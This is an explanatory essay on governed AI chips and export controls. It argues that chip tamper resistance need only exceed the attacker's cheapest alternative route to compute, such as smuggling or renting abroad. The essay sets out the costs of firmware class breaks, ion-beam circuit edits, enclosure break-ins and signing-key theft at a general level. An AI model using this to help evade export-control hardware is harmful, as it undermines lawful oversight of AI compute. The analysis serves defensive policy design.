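# How hard must a governed AI chip be to break? The attacker's next-best route to compute as the benchmark

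## What is ungoverned compute, and what routes lead to it?

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, thousands of operations at a time. The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of it, and the United States restricts who may have the best chips. In recent years researchers, and later members of Congress, have proposed that the chips themselves help enforce such restrictions.

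A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in controls on where it works, who can use it and what for. Ungoverned compute is computing power that someone can use without being detected or restricted by such controls or by export law. A company or government that wants ungoverned compute can try to break the controls on a governed chip, or try one of several other routes.

### What the chips do and what US law restricts

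An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. A leading developer uses many thousands of linked chips for this over weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per answer than training does in total. But a service with millions of users also needs many chips for inference, and many newer models give better answers when they do more arithmetic on each one.

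Governments regulate AI through chips because data and algorithms are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 existing and proposed controls, gives the usual reasons: big training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count calculations. The US government officially justifies its controls on security grounds. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it is meant to hinder.

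The controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022 and have since grown "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to supply chips above a set performance level to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The November rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to forbidden buyers. It also covers overseas data centres that rent out large-scale computing power to Chinese companies. US-headquartered firms can still ship to their own sites in those five countries if the exporter reports it. Separate controls cover the machines that make advanced chips.

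A licence requirement can still allow sales. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, case by case. By August limited numbers were arriving, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

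### Controls that a chip could carry

The proposal to put enforcement on the chip took its present form in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS argued that export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has left the seller. A later CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

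The January report proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, current software and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Much of this technology is already on the market, and iPhones use similar means to block the installation of unauthorised apps. But CNAS also warned that manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

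Remote attestation is the furthest along of these controls. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, signs the result with the key and sends it to a server, which compares it with known good values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, offers this check daily or on demand for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation.

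Location verification can use the same kind of key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light is a third slower in glass fibre, so the practical limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

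Several groups have working versions of location checks for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on H100s. The experiments in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) recognised each chip by tiny timing differences in its circuits instead of a built-in key. With 167 measuring points on the internet, they placed one older Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys, and they located a newer chip to within 44 kilometres. This method suits cooperative hosts, because an uncooperative one can stop answering.

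On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a mechanism of this kind on exported chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill is being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill.

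Nvidia's tool only reports. Its software on the customer's machine can read data but cannot change how a chip runs. When Nvidia presented an earlier, optional version, it stated that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. If an owner removes the software, the reports stop. This may prompt an inspection, but a smuggler would still have a working chip.

Usage metering and operating licences would close that gap, but both are still mostly proposals. A usage meter counts how much arithmetic a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control, because Nvidia meant them for debugging and anyone who can use the firmware interfaces can access them. He also cites an assessment that found no working prototype of a meter that the owner cannot reset.

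An operating licence is a renewable cryptographic permission that a governed chip needs to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens it to a temporary password, valid for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. One scheme in Ansari's survey would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, it can check a licence offline, and the operator can bring in the next one by hand.

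*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block halts a piece of essential circuitry when its permission runs out. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects each block will need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against the electrical attacks that payment-card makers have faced for years.

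CNAS estimated that engineering these controls would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari's survey adds about four more years for the new chips to spread widely. Fitting a secure processor and a sealed enclosure around existing chips might be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests one or two years for development and another for production and retrofitting. In the meantime, the chips already in data centres keep working without these controls.

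### Resistance, evidence and response

An attacker may own the machine that contains a chip's controls. Tamper resistance is how much money, time and skill an attacker with physical access to the chip needs to defeat those controls. Similarly, a bicycle lock only delays a thief who has the right saw. Hardening is whatever the defender spends to increase tamper resistance.

Tamper evidence means that an attempt to tamper leaves traces an inspector can find. The plastic ring on a medicine bottle doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but it snaps the first time someone does, so the next person can tell. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research into special seals and camera systems that would do the same for AI chips already in service. CNAS says this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and treats full tamper-proofing as a later goal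 that would make visits less necessary.

A device with tamper response reacts to a break-in by itself, like a cash-transport case that stains the banknotes when a robber forces it open. For an AI chip, an enclosure wipes the secret keys when someone cuts into it, and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. An attacker who practises on such devices loses a chip with each mistake.

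### Who the attackers are

"Attacker" is meant broadly here. CNAS uses the similar word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker by what they can realistically do.

A firm that wants to avoid a cost will mostly use software attacks. It can alter poorly protected firmware, look for flaws in the licence check or disguise one kind of workload as another. A well-funded private group in a permissive country can also attack the hardware with commercially available tools. It can measure a chip's power draw to extract the keys, or jolt the voltage at the right instant to make a licence check malfunction. A state has laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and alter its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari thinks it economically implausible, even for a state, to do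 this to thousands of chips one at a time. He is more concerned about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

How openly an attacker acts matters as well as its skill. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company that depends on future shipments has reason to fear the consequences of breaking a seal, but a government that has stopped admitting inspectors has little reason to.

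Ansari concludes that tamper resistance need not be perfect. It should make circumvention cost more than compliance for firms and private groups, and states that attempt it should face a real chance of detection. But an attacker has alternatives to tampering other than compliance.

### The routes

A route is one way of getting ungoverned compute, or a result that would otherwise need it. There are six to consider.

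- **Tampering:** the attacker obtains governed chips and defeats their controls.
- **Smuggling:** the attacker buys restricted chips through intermediaries and moves them to a place where export law forbids them.
- **Renting abroad:** the attacker uses chips in another country over a network and never imports them.
- **Domestic or legally sold chips:** the attacker buys what its own country's industry makes, or what foreign sellers may lawfully supply.
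- **Better algorithms:** the attacker finds methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic.
- **Copied or stolen models:** the attacker trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which is called distillation, or steals the finished weights.

Smuggling yields hardware, renting yields hours on someone else's machines, and a better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed. To compare these routes, analysts commonly count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second at a precision common in training. A chip with a third of that speed counts as a third of an H100-equivalent, so 3,000 of them make 1,000. An algorithm that halves the arithmetic for a job that once took 1,000 H100-equivalents counts as 500.

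The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 300 years to do that many, and a thousand would need about 116 days. Real clusters never reach full speed, so the training would usually take two or three times as long.

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, even though its larger, faster memory makes it noticeably better at running big models.

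## Why should the next-best route decide how hard a chip must be to break?

An attacker who breaks the controls on a governed chip wants the computing power behind them. If smuggling or renting gives it the same computing power for less, it has no reason to touch the controls, however weak they are. This leads to an argument about how strong they need to be:

1. The attacker wants compute, or a result that takes compute. A broken chip is only a means to that.
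2. Several routes lead there. Each has a full cost, which is the money, delay and expected penalty per unit of usable compute.
3. The attacker takes the route with the lowest full cost.
4. It therefore tampers only while tampering costs less than the cheapest other route. The full cost of that other route is the benchmark.
5. Once tampering costs more than the benchmark, further hardening changes nothing the attacker does, because it has already gone elsewhere.

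Hardening is still useful below the benchmark. As long as tampering is the cheapest route, making it more expensive raises the attacker's cost of compute. Once tampering costs as much as the next-best route, further hardening doesn't raise that cost, because the attacker can use the other route instead.

The argument assumes that the attacker can and will switch routes. The attacker must know roughly what each route costs, and the other routes must provide a usable substitute for an unlocked chip.

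### The break-even point

Tampering has two kinds of cost. The attacker pays once to develop the attack: engineers, laboratory time and chips to practise on. Call this *F*. It then pays *m* for each chip it unlocks, for labour and for the chips it ruins along the way. If it unlocks *Q* chips, then

cost of tampering per chip = *F*/*Q* + *m*

The benchmark, *B*, and the cost of tampering both exclude the chip's ordinary price. Tampering is cheaper when *F*/*Q* + *m* is less than *B*, which happens when *Q* is greater than *F*/(*B* − *m*).

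In an invented example, developing the attack costs $100 million, unlocking each chip costs $2,000, and the next-best route costs an extra $20,000 per chip. Each unlocked chip then saves the attacker $18,000, so the attacker recovers the $100 million after about 5,600 chips.

| Chips unlocked | Development cost per chip | Total tampering cost per chip | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 | Next-best |
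| 5,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | Next-best |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | Tampering |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Tampering |

To keep tampering more expensive than the next-best route even for an attacker who needs 100,000 chips, the defender can make the attack harder to develop, until *F* reaches $1.8 billion, or make each chip harder to unlock, until *m* reaches $19,000.

As the attacker seeks more chips, a high *m* deters tampering better than a high development cost does. If the attacker wants 200,000 chips, the $1.8 billion comes to $9,000 per chip, and tampering costs $11,000 per chip in total. With *m* at $19,000, it would cost $19,500 per chip, almost as much as the next-best route. If *m* is $20,000 or more, tampering is never cheaper than that route at any scale, even if the attack costs nothing to develop.

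The worst case for the defender is a class break, an attack that works cheaply on every chip of the same design once someone has developed it. The off-switch proposal in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is largely meant to prevent this. An attacker with an ion beam would have to make thousands of precise edits on one chip, then start again on the next. But a logical flaw in the design, or theft of the private key that signs the licences, could still open every chip at once. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips so that a thief could unlock only one batch, which puts a ceiling on *Q* in the formula.

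The example assumes the attack works. If it has an even chance of failing, the break-even point doubles to about 11,100 chips, because an attacker who fails has spent the $100 million and still has to pay for the other route. The example also keeps the benchmark at $20,000 no matter how many chips the attacker needs, although a smuggling network or a rental market can run short of chips and become more expensive.

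### Attack trees and the cost to break

An old idea in computer security is that a system is only as secure as its cheapest way in. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gave this idea a standard form, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. To open a safe, for instance, a burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange in advance for someone to install it badly.

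The attacker's cost is that of the cheapest route to the goal, and a route with several steps costs the sum of those steps. Tampering with a governed chip and renting compute are alternative routes. For a buyer legally barred from owning the chip, the tampering route includes the cost of obtaining the chip as well as the cost of breaking it.

Schneier's safe also shows the limit of strengthening only one branch. In his made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the price of a bribe rises to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because an attacker can hire thugs to threaten the person for that amount. Raising the price of a bribe above $60,000 therefore doesn't make the safe more expensive to open.

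Schneier saw the same mistake in encrypted e-mail, where users worried about the length of their keys even though an attacker could far more easily record their typing. He compared longer keys to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would protect better. The method spread widely. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer counted more than 30 variants of it and related techniques by 2013.

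To use such a diagram, a defender has to put a price on each branch. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed a measure called the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness. To measure it, he proposed that the maker offer a reward for each new weakness, fix what people report, and raise the reward over time. When the reports stop, the cost to break is at least as high as the reward on offer. Ozment (2004) analysed this scheme as an auction and found fundamental problems with it.

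A similar exercise could estimate *F* for AI chips. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's chips. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence about states than about private hackers, because a government laboratory that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

Schechter illustrated the measure with a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000, which might be strong enough to protect $100. A footnote adds that the thief must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. When chips share a design, an attacker can spread the cost of breaking it over many chips.

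Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* considers a thief who finds one flaw in a product that many organisations use and robs them in turn. An organisation can't assume it is safe just because finding the flaw costs more than its own valuables are worth, since the thief weighs that cost against the total value of everyone's valuables.

For governed chips, *Q* can therefore include the chips of many buyers. In the invented example, a buyer who wants 500 chips and develops the attack alone would pay $202,000 per chip. If 20 such buyers share the work, or all buy the finished attack from one seller, the cost falls to $12,000 per chip. Tampering is then cheaper than the next-best route for all of them, though none could have afforded to develop the attack alone.

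Schechter and Smith also calculated what a flaw is worth to a thief who uses it repeatedly. That value is the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that a theft exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. If that chance is 1%, the thief can expect about 100 thefts. If defenders double it to 2%, they halve the flaw's value without making any single theft harder.

The same thing can happen with chips. The security module that CNAS proposed would force owners to install repaired firmware once the manufacturer knew of a flaw. If the repair in the invented example arrives after the attacker has unlocked 3,000 chips, the attacker will have paid over $35,000 per chip and would have done better to take the other route.

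But Schechter and Smith describe a thief who avoids this by robbing everyone at once, before the makers can respond. An attacker could likewise stockpile governed chips and unlock them together. If the flaw is in the circuits, the manufacturer may be unable to repair chips it has already sold.

### What metal detectors did to hijacking

All of this assumes that attackers switch when one route becomes harder. The best-known test of this assumption comes from research on terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind, and estimated how those numbers changed after a policy took effect. They tested six policies, including metal detectors at airports.

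US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Until then the world had seen more than 16 hijackings of aircraft per quarter, according to Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. He gives these estimates from the 1993 study for the change per quarter after the detectors arrived:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
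|---|---|
| Hijackings of aircraft | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

In 1978 the economist William Landes counted only hijackings and found far fewer of them in the three years after metal detectors arrived, as the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* recounts. Enders and Sandler counted other attacks too, and found that these had increased by more than hijackings had fallen.

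Something similar happened at embassies. After the United States fortified its missions in October 1976, Sandler reports, attacks on them fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But assassins then killed more diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings.

The fall in hijackings is well supported. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used a different method and also found that new attempts became less likely once airports had detectors and police at checkpoints.

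The evidence for switching is thinner. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises their results on airports, which combine five studies. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The net change was too small to distinguish from zero. That looks like almost complete substitution, but four of the five studies drew on data from the same two decades, so they aren't five independent tests. A before-and-after comparison also can't entirely separate the effect of the metal detectors from that of other changes in the 1970s.

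Buyers of compute should find it easier to switch methods than terrorists did, because a smuggled H100 does the same arithmetic as an unlocked one. A kidnapping is a poor replacement for a hijacking if the aim is to hold a planeload of passengers while the world's media watch. But a company that has never dealt with smugglers would need time to become good at it, and some buyers would rather go without the compute than break the law.

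In the 1993 results, however, the detectors reduced some other kinds of attack as well as hijackings, including incidents involving diplomats. So making one route harder sometimes makes a neighbouring one harder too. For example, a control that resists tampering might also make a smuggled chip less useful.

Sandler adds that the terrorists adapted by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, neither of which set off the detectors. Media accounts then spread these methods to other groups, which used them without having to develop their own. Similarly, every owner of the same chip could use a class break developed by one laboratory.

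### Four yardsticks for "hard enough"

A defender could use at least four standards to decide whether a chip is hard enough to break. The defender could require that the chip be unbreakable, or that breaking it cost more than complying with the rules, more than the unlocked compute is worth, or more than the attacker's next-best route to compute.

The first is common in proposals for international agreements. For instance, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "tamper-proof" limits on how many calculations a chip can do. The paper acknowledges that users might get around even an unbreakable limit by splitting a large job into smaller ones that each stay under it.

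"Tamper-proof" also rarely means unbreakable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a chip tamper-proof if tampering is impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if only some relevant attackers lack the budget. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips.

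But an attacker's budget is a poor guide to how much it would choose to spend on tampering. Suppose breaking the chips takes the whole $1 billion. For 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 each, five times the $20,000 benchmark in the invented example, so the designers made the chips much harder to break than necessary. For 100,000 chips, it is $10,000 each, half the benchmark, so an attacker with a little more money would tamper.

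Ansari applies the second standard, that breaking a chip should be more expensive than complying, to companies and private groups, while for states he relies on detection. His three tiers of attacker resemble a scheme IBM published in 1991, which separated clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* now calls IBM's scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders rent equipment that only funded organisations once had. Ansari's tiers may blur in the same way, so it is safer to ask what a particular attack costs than who is likely to attempt it.

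The cost of compliance is a sensible standard for a company that can get what it wants legally. If a licence costs $1,000 per chip and breaking the chip costs $5,000, the company will buy the licence, even if smuggling would cost $20,000. But a buyer legally barred from having the chips can comply only by going without them. Compliance then costs that buyer whatever the compute would have been worth, so Ansari's standard becomes the third one, the value unlocked.

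Schechter's example of the $1,000 system and the $100 prize uses that third standard. Schneier used it too when he said that if the contents of a safe are worth $100,000, its owner can ignore every attack that costs more. It is the right standard when the attacker has no other way to get the prize, as with the contents of a particular safe, but an attacker who wants compute can usually get it elsewhere.

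The next table gives three invented buyers for whom the standards disagree. All figures are per chip, on top of its ordinary price.

| Buyer | Cost to break | Cost to comply | Value of the compute | Next-best route | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that can get a licence | $5,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Complies |
| Barred buyer with a valuable project | $25,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Takes the next-best route |
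| Barred buyer with a marginal project | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | Gives up |

All of these chips can be broken, but nobody breaks them. For the company, a defender who went by the next-best route would make the chip cost $20,000 to break, when $1,000 was enough. For the barred buyer with a valuable project, a defender who went by the value of the compute would aim for $50,000, though the buyer would already switch to another route at $20,000. The buyer with the marginal project gives up at $8,000, well before the next-best route matters.

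So a chip is hard enough for a given buyer when breaking it costs more than the lowest of the other three figures. Export controls are mainly aimed at buyers like the one in the middle row, who want the compute very much but are barred by law. For them, the figure to use is the cost of the next-best route, as long as it is less than the compute is worth.

If governments closed the other routes, perhaps under a treaty with inspections, that would no longer be true. The benchmark would rise until the attacker preferred to give up, and the defender would again have to compare the cost of tampering with the value of the compute. That value could be enormous to a state that believed its security was at stake, so the defender would have good reason to want a chip as close to unbreakable as possible.

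A defender also has to decide whose next-best route counts. A government with an established smuggling network might pay $20,000 extra per chip, while a private group without contacts pays $60,000. Raising the cost of breaking a chip from $20,000 to $60,000 would not keep the government from getting compute, but it could stop the group from tampering.

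## What would it cost to defeat the controls on a governed chip?

No one has published an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the controls on a governed AI chip, and most of those controls don't exist yet. But it is fairly clear what would make up the cost, and attacks on smaller security chips give some prices to start from.

### What the attacker pays for

The break-even formula has a one-off cost of developing the attack, *F*, and a cost per chip, *m*. The cost per chip depends on how well the attack works when repeated. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that whether a physical attack can scale depends on its success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip takes.

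The success rate matters so much because AI chips are expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, which dates from 2023. If a failed attempt destroys the chip, the attacker has to buy another one. At that price, ruined chips add the following to the cost of each chip that works:

| Attempts that succeed | Chips bought per working chip | Cost of ruined chips per working chip |
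|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | $1,600 |
| 75% | 1.33 | $10,000 |
| 60% | 1.67 | $20,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $30,000 |
| 25% | 4 | $90,000 |

In the invented example, the next-best route cost an extra $20,000 per chip. A control that destroys the chip in 40% of attempts to defeat it would add as much to the cost of each working chip, even if the labour were free. A buyer who gets its chips from smugglers also pays the smugglers' markup on every chip it ruins. But attackers improve with practice, so many of the failures will come early, and those will add little to the cost per chip for an attacker who wants 100,000 chips.

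Delay also costs money, because chips become outdated quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. If a $30,000 chip has three useful years left and sits unused for one of them while the attack is developed, the attacker loses about $10,000. The attacker can avoid most of this loss by developing the attack on a few samples and buying the rest later, but the manufacturer may have fixed the weakness by then.

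The attacker also has to buy the governed chip. Smuggling requires buying a chip too, so the ordinary price of the chips that end up working cancels out when comparing the two routes. That price still counts when the alternative is renting compute or using a better algorithm.

### Why a class break costs so little per chip

Chips of the same design share features such as their firmware, circuits and sometimes a key. A class break exploits a weakness in something they share, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new weakness for each chip.

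Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* contrasts two kinds of smartcards, which are plastic cards with a small security chip. Satellite television companies often put the same secret key in every subscriber's card, so a pirate who extracted it once could sell hundreds of thousands of counterfeits. Each bank card has its own key, so a thief who extracts one can rob only one account.

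Separate keys help less if someone can steal the whole list. According to documents from Edward Snowden, the British intelligence agency GCHQ stole the keys to millions of SIM cards by hacking the process their manufacturer, Gemalto, used to load the keys. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar problem for AI chips. A designer could encrypt a chip's firmware so that the chip stops working if someone breaks its seal. But an attacker who got the unencrypted firmware once could revive every such chip, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

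The television companies made pirates pay for the attack repeatedly. They gave each card several keys or algorithms and used only some of them at first. When counterfeits appeared, the company broadcast a signal that switched the genuine cards to unused keys or algorithms, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack. A chip manufacturer that can force firmware updates could do much the same, which would make *F* a recurring cost.

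### What attacks on other security chips have cost

Anderson gives several figures for breaking commercial security hardware. None of them is for an AI chip.

| Date | Target or service | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Copying the circuit design of a typical smartcard, at a commercial laboratory in China | $30,000 |
| 2019–20 | Hiring an ion-beam machine that can alter circuits | About $100 an hour |
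| 2016 | Passcode lock of an iPhone 5c | About five months for one researcher |
| 2007 | Well-protected single-chip products | Up to a year, over $1 million, no certainty of success |
| From 2000 | Lock on PlayStation 2 accessories | Several years and millions of dollars |

These costs have both risen and fallen. In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that could protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 banks and television companies had made attacks much harder. By 2019 attackers were catching up, because laboratory equipment kept improving while most security chips still used older, larger circuits. Anderson expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands.

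An AI chip is much bigger than a smartcard, and its circuits are much finer, which makes them harder to read or alter. The Chinese laboratories charged about 30 cents per logic gate, a small circuit of roughly four transistors. At that rate, copying all 80 billion transistors of an H100 would cost $6 billion. But an attacker needs to understand only the parts that enforce the control, which may be tiny. Copying a security circuit of 40,000 transistors would cost $3,000 at the same rate. Even if the finer circuits made this a hundred times more expensive, $300,000 would be a small expense for anyone who wants thousands of AI chips.

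But smartcard makers have spent decades protecting their chips against people with physical access to them, while AI chip makers have mostly been concerned with other threats.

### Firmware locks on existing hardware

The quickest way to govern a chip is to put the control in its firmware and rely on security features it already has. Petrie and Aarne say it may be possible to add an operating licence to existing chips this way. The chip checks a cryptographic signature when it starts up and runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

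This puts most of the attacker's cost into *F*. If the firmware has a flaw that software can exploit, unlocking another chip costs almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne add that, on chips without the right protection, an attacker with physical access can sometimes get unsigned firmware past the check. That takes some work on each chip, but the attacker can reuse the method.

Nvidia's current security features are part of its confidential computing system, which was designed to keep a customer's data private from whoever runs the data centre, not to enforce controls on the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of that system, says it isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that, without a major effort, controls built into the AI chip itself will have design flaws that nobody can repair.

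Suppose it costs $1 million to break a firmware lock, as it did to break the better smartcards of 2007, and almost nothing per chip after that. If the next-best route to compute costs $20,000 per chip, the attack pays for itself after 50 chips. A $100 million attack would pay for itself after 5,000. Petrie and Aarne report that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000, so a $100 million attack would be too expensive for one cluster of DeepSeek's size but worthwhile for one of Meta's.

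### A hardened enclosure

The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing and can stop it. The enclosure destroys the AI chip when it detects a break-in, so an attacker has to get through every enclosure separately and risks losing a chip each time. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal as making break-ins technically impossible, but also proposes the easier goal of making them too expensive per device to be worthwhile.

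Similar enclosures have protected banks' cryptographic equipment for decades. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating, level 4, under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking an earlier IBM device with that rating. They never found a way through its hardware, but they extracted keys by exploiting flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted. An enclosure doesn't protect against such flaws, and the same exploit works on every device with the same software.

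Anderson describes a huge gap between level 4 and level 3, and says a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 device. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018) tested 115 samples of a protective cover made with ordinary circuit-board technology. The cover needs no battery and should be easier to mass-produce, but they aimed for security comparable to level 3.

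AI chips are also awkward to enclose. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or the heat has to cross its wall. Enclosing a whole server rack would be quicker than enclosing each chip, but then a single break-in exposes every chip in the rack. If opening an enclosure costs $500,000, few attackers will bother for one chip. With 72 chips inside, as in one of Nvidia's current racks, the cost is about $7,000 per chip.

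An attacker could bypass the enclosure by diverting chips before they are sealed inside. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographically pairing each AI chip with its own guarantee processor, so that the chip won't run without that processor.

Petrie and Aarne's 2024 report called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025 they thought states probably could. Both reports leave open the cost per device, which is needed to compare this attack with other routes to compute.

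### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, September 2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, which would force an attacker to do the most new work per chip.

Each block performs a small but necessary task, such as directing data left or right. It keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on and runs down with use. To refill it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so old licences can't be reused. The block holds a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

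Someone who attacks the hardware has to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The cost of this depends very heavily on how often an alteration goes wrong. Suppose the attacker must alter 5,000 blocks and one mistake ruins the chip. These figures again use a $30,000 chip:

| Alterations that succeed | Chips that survive all 5,000 | Cost of ruined chips per working chip |
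|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 95% | $1,500 |
| 99.99% | 61% | $19,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | $4.4 million |

Nobody has published a success rate for such work on an AI chip. Petrie notes that the circuits of these chips are too fine for the most common ion-beam machines.

The attacker would also need a lot of machine time. At five minutes per alteration, one chip would take about 417 hours and cost about $42,000 at the $100 an hour that Anderson quotes for ordinary machines. To unlock 10,000 chips in a year, the attacker would need about 475 machines running day and night, even if it never ruined a chip. This supports Ansari's view that states won't attack chips one at a time in large numbers.

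The arithmetic holds only if the blocks are independent. An attacker might find a path through the chip that no block guards, or a flaw that all the blocks share. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. He would also require several parties to cooperate in signing licences, because an attacker who steals the signing keys doesn't have to alter the chip.

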